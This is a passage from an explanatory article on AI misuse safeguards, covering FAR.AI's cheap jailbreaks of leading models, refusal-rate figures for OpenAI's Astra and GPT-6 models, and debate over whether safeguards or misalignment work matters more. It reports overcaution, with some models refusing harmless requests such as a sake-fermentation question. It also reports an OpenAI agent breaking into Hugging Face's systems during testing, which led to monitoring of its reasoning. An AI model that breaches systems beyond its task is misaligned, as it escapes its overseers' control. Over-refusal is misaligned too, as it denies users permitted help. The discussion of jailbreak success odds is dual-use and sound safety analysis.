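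Moving to another service does make things harder for an attacker. Each new service is another chance for somebody to notice them, and some attackers will settle for a less ambitious plan. A worse model may also give worse help, but attackers may not need to use one, since the two products that FAR.AI broke for under $300 were among the leading models.

FAR.AI argues more convincingly that the weaker companies could fix the problem. Every weakness it found can be exploited by a known type of attack that other developers already defend against in their products. FAR.AI has turned these defences into a minimum standard, which governments could require their suppliers to meet. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but a developer whose model falls short has left out protections that its competitors provide.

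Some companies evidently won't fix a jailbreak just because someone reports it. Gleave describes reporting the same kind of serious universal jailbreak to different developers. One treated it as a top priority, and another replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". Publishing a ranking puts some pressure on the second company, but customers who never ask its models about weapons have little reason to leave.

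Gleave expects that even if every American developer matched the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Closing the gap between companies would still remove the easiest route to misuse and leave regulators and researchers with the narrower problem of what to do about models that people run themselves.

### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

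When Anthropic's safeguards lead advertised for machine-learning specialists in 2025, one commenter replied that most people who could do the job could do something even better, such as working on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. The commenter thought misalignment was the greater danger and misuse through a company's own service was much closer to being solved. They also argued that solving it would prevent only a small part of all misuse, since people could turn to open-weight or stolen models. They expected most misuse through company services to involve other developers' models, and doubted that Anthropic's work would help those developers.

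The safeguards lead agreed that alignment was extremely important but disputed the last point. The lead argued that good practice at one company encourages others to improve, citing their own time at Google DeepMind, when they were "meaningfully influenced by things that Anthropic did". Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its methods.

Later events support both of them. OpenAI began using classifiers that read activations in July 2026, six months after Anthropic published a similar design, and Google researchers have published work on probes for Gemini. Practices do seem to spread between companies, although these companies might have reached the same ideas independently. But FAR.AI could still jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278 about a year and a half after Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers, so publishing a method doesn't ensure that competitors will pay to implement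 it.

Another commenter thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might also help against misalignment. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. One of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Gleave sees this as a failure of internal monitoring. OpenAI now uses software to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation automatically. This is very similar to monitoring users for misuse, but applied to the model.

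The same commenter still advised people who mainly worry about misalignment to work on it directly, which seems sensible for someone equally good at alignment and safeguards work. The advice is a weaker argument for moving an experienced fraud investigator into alignment research. It also doesn't justify a company neglecting safeguards, because the company will have dangerous users this year whatever its researchers later discover about alignment. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated in 2025 that more than 100 people worked full-time on safeguards of this kind, which is not many for services with hundreds of millions of users.

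### Would more robust models end the need?

Gleave now thinks defenders can win "with the right technologies" on one important problem, stopping attackers from getting a language model's detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. For most of a decade, he had believed that attackers would always have the advantage. An attacker can fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to see, but to misuse a chatbot, the attacker has to make the model understand the harmful task and keep it cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

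Gleave's view is much more hopeful than Carlini's, but it takes the monitor into account. A model that refused reliably without a monitor would be a greater achievement, and there are signs of progress towards one. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. Four outside companies tested Astra together with its other safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

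OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its testers had advantages that outsiders lack, including access to Astra's private reasoning. A 97.3% refusal rate also offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Some prompts probably always fail and others nearly always work, so the real odds depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI recognises this problem and has another test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

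Models will not become robust merely by becoming more capable. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, with differences in capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness depended instead on how much effort the company had put into its defences. It also varies within OpenAI's GPT-6 family. On the high-risk biology prompts, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% and the smallest model, Luna, refused 73.8%. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher scores reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests too.

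Making any model stricter tends to make it refuse more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the work described in earlier sections has nothing to do with jailbreaks. The Russian procurement network asked Claude for price lists and tender documents, which even a model that could not be jailbroken would have supplied. A thief who takes over an approved researcher's account gets answers that the model is supposed to give the researcher. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT refused the attacker more than 1,800 times. Even if all of those refusals were correct, they did not alert anyone that she was dangerous.

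More robust models could still make real-time blocking less intrusive. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin. When Gleave asked the model how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. If Anthropic could rely on Fable itself to refuse dangerous requests, it could let the model answer harmless questions like this one.
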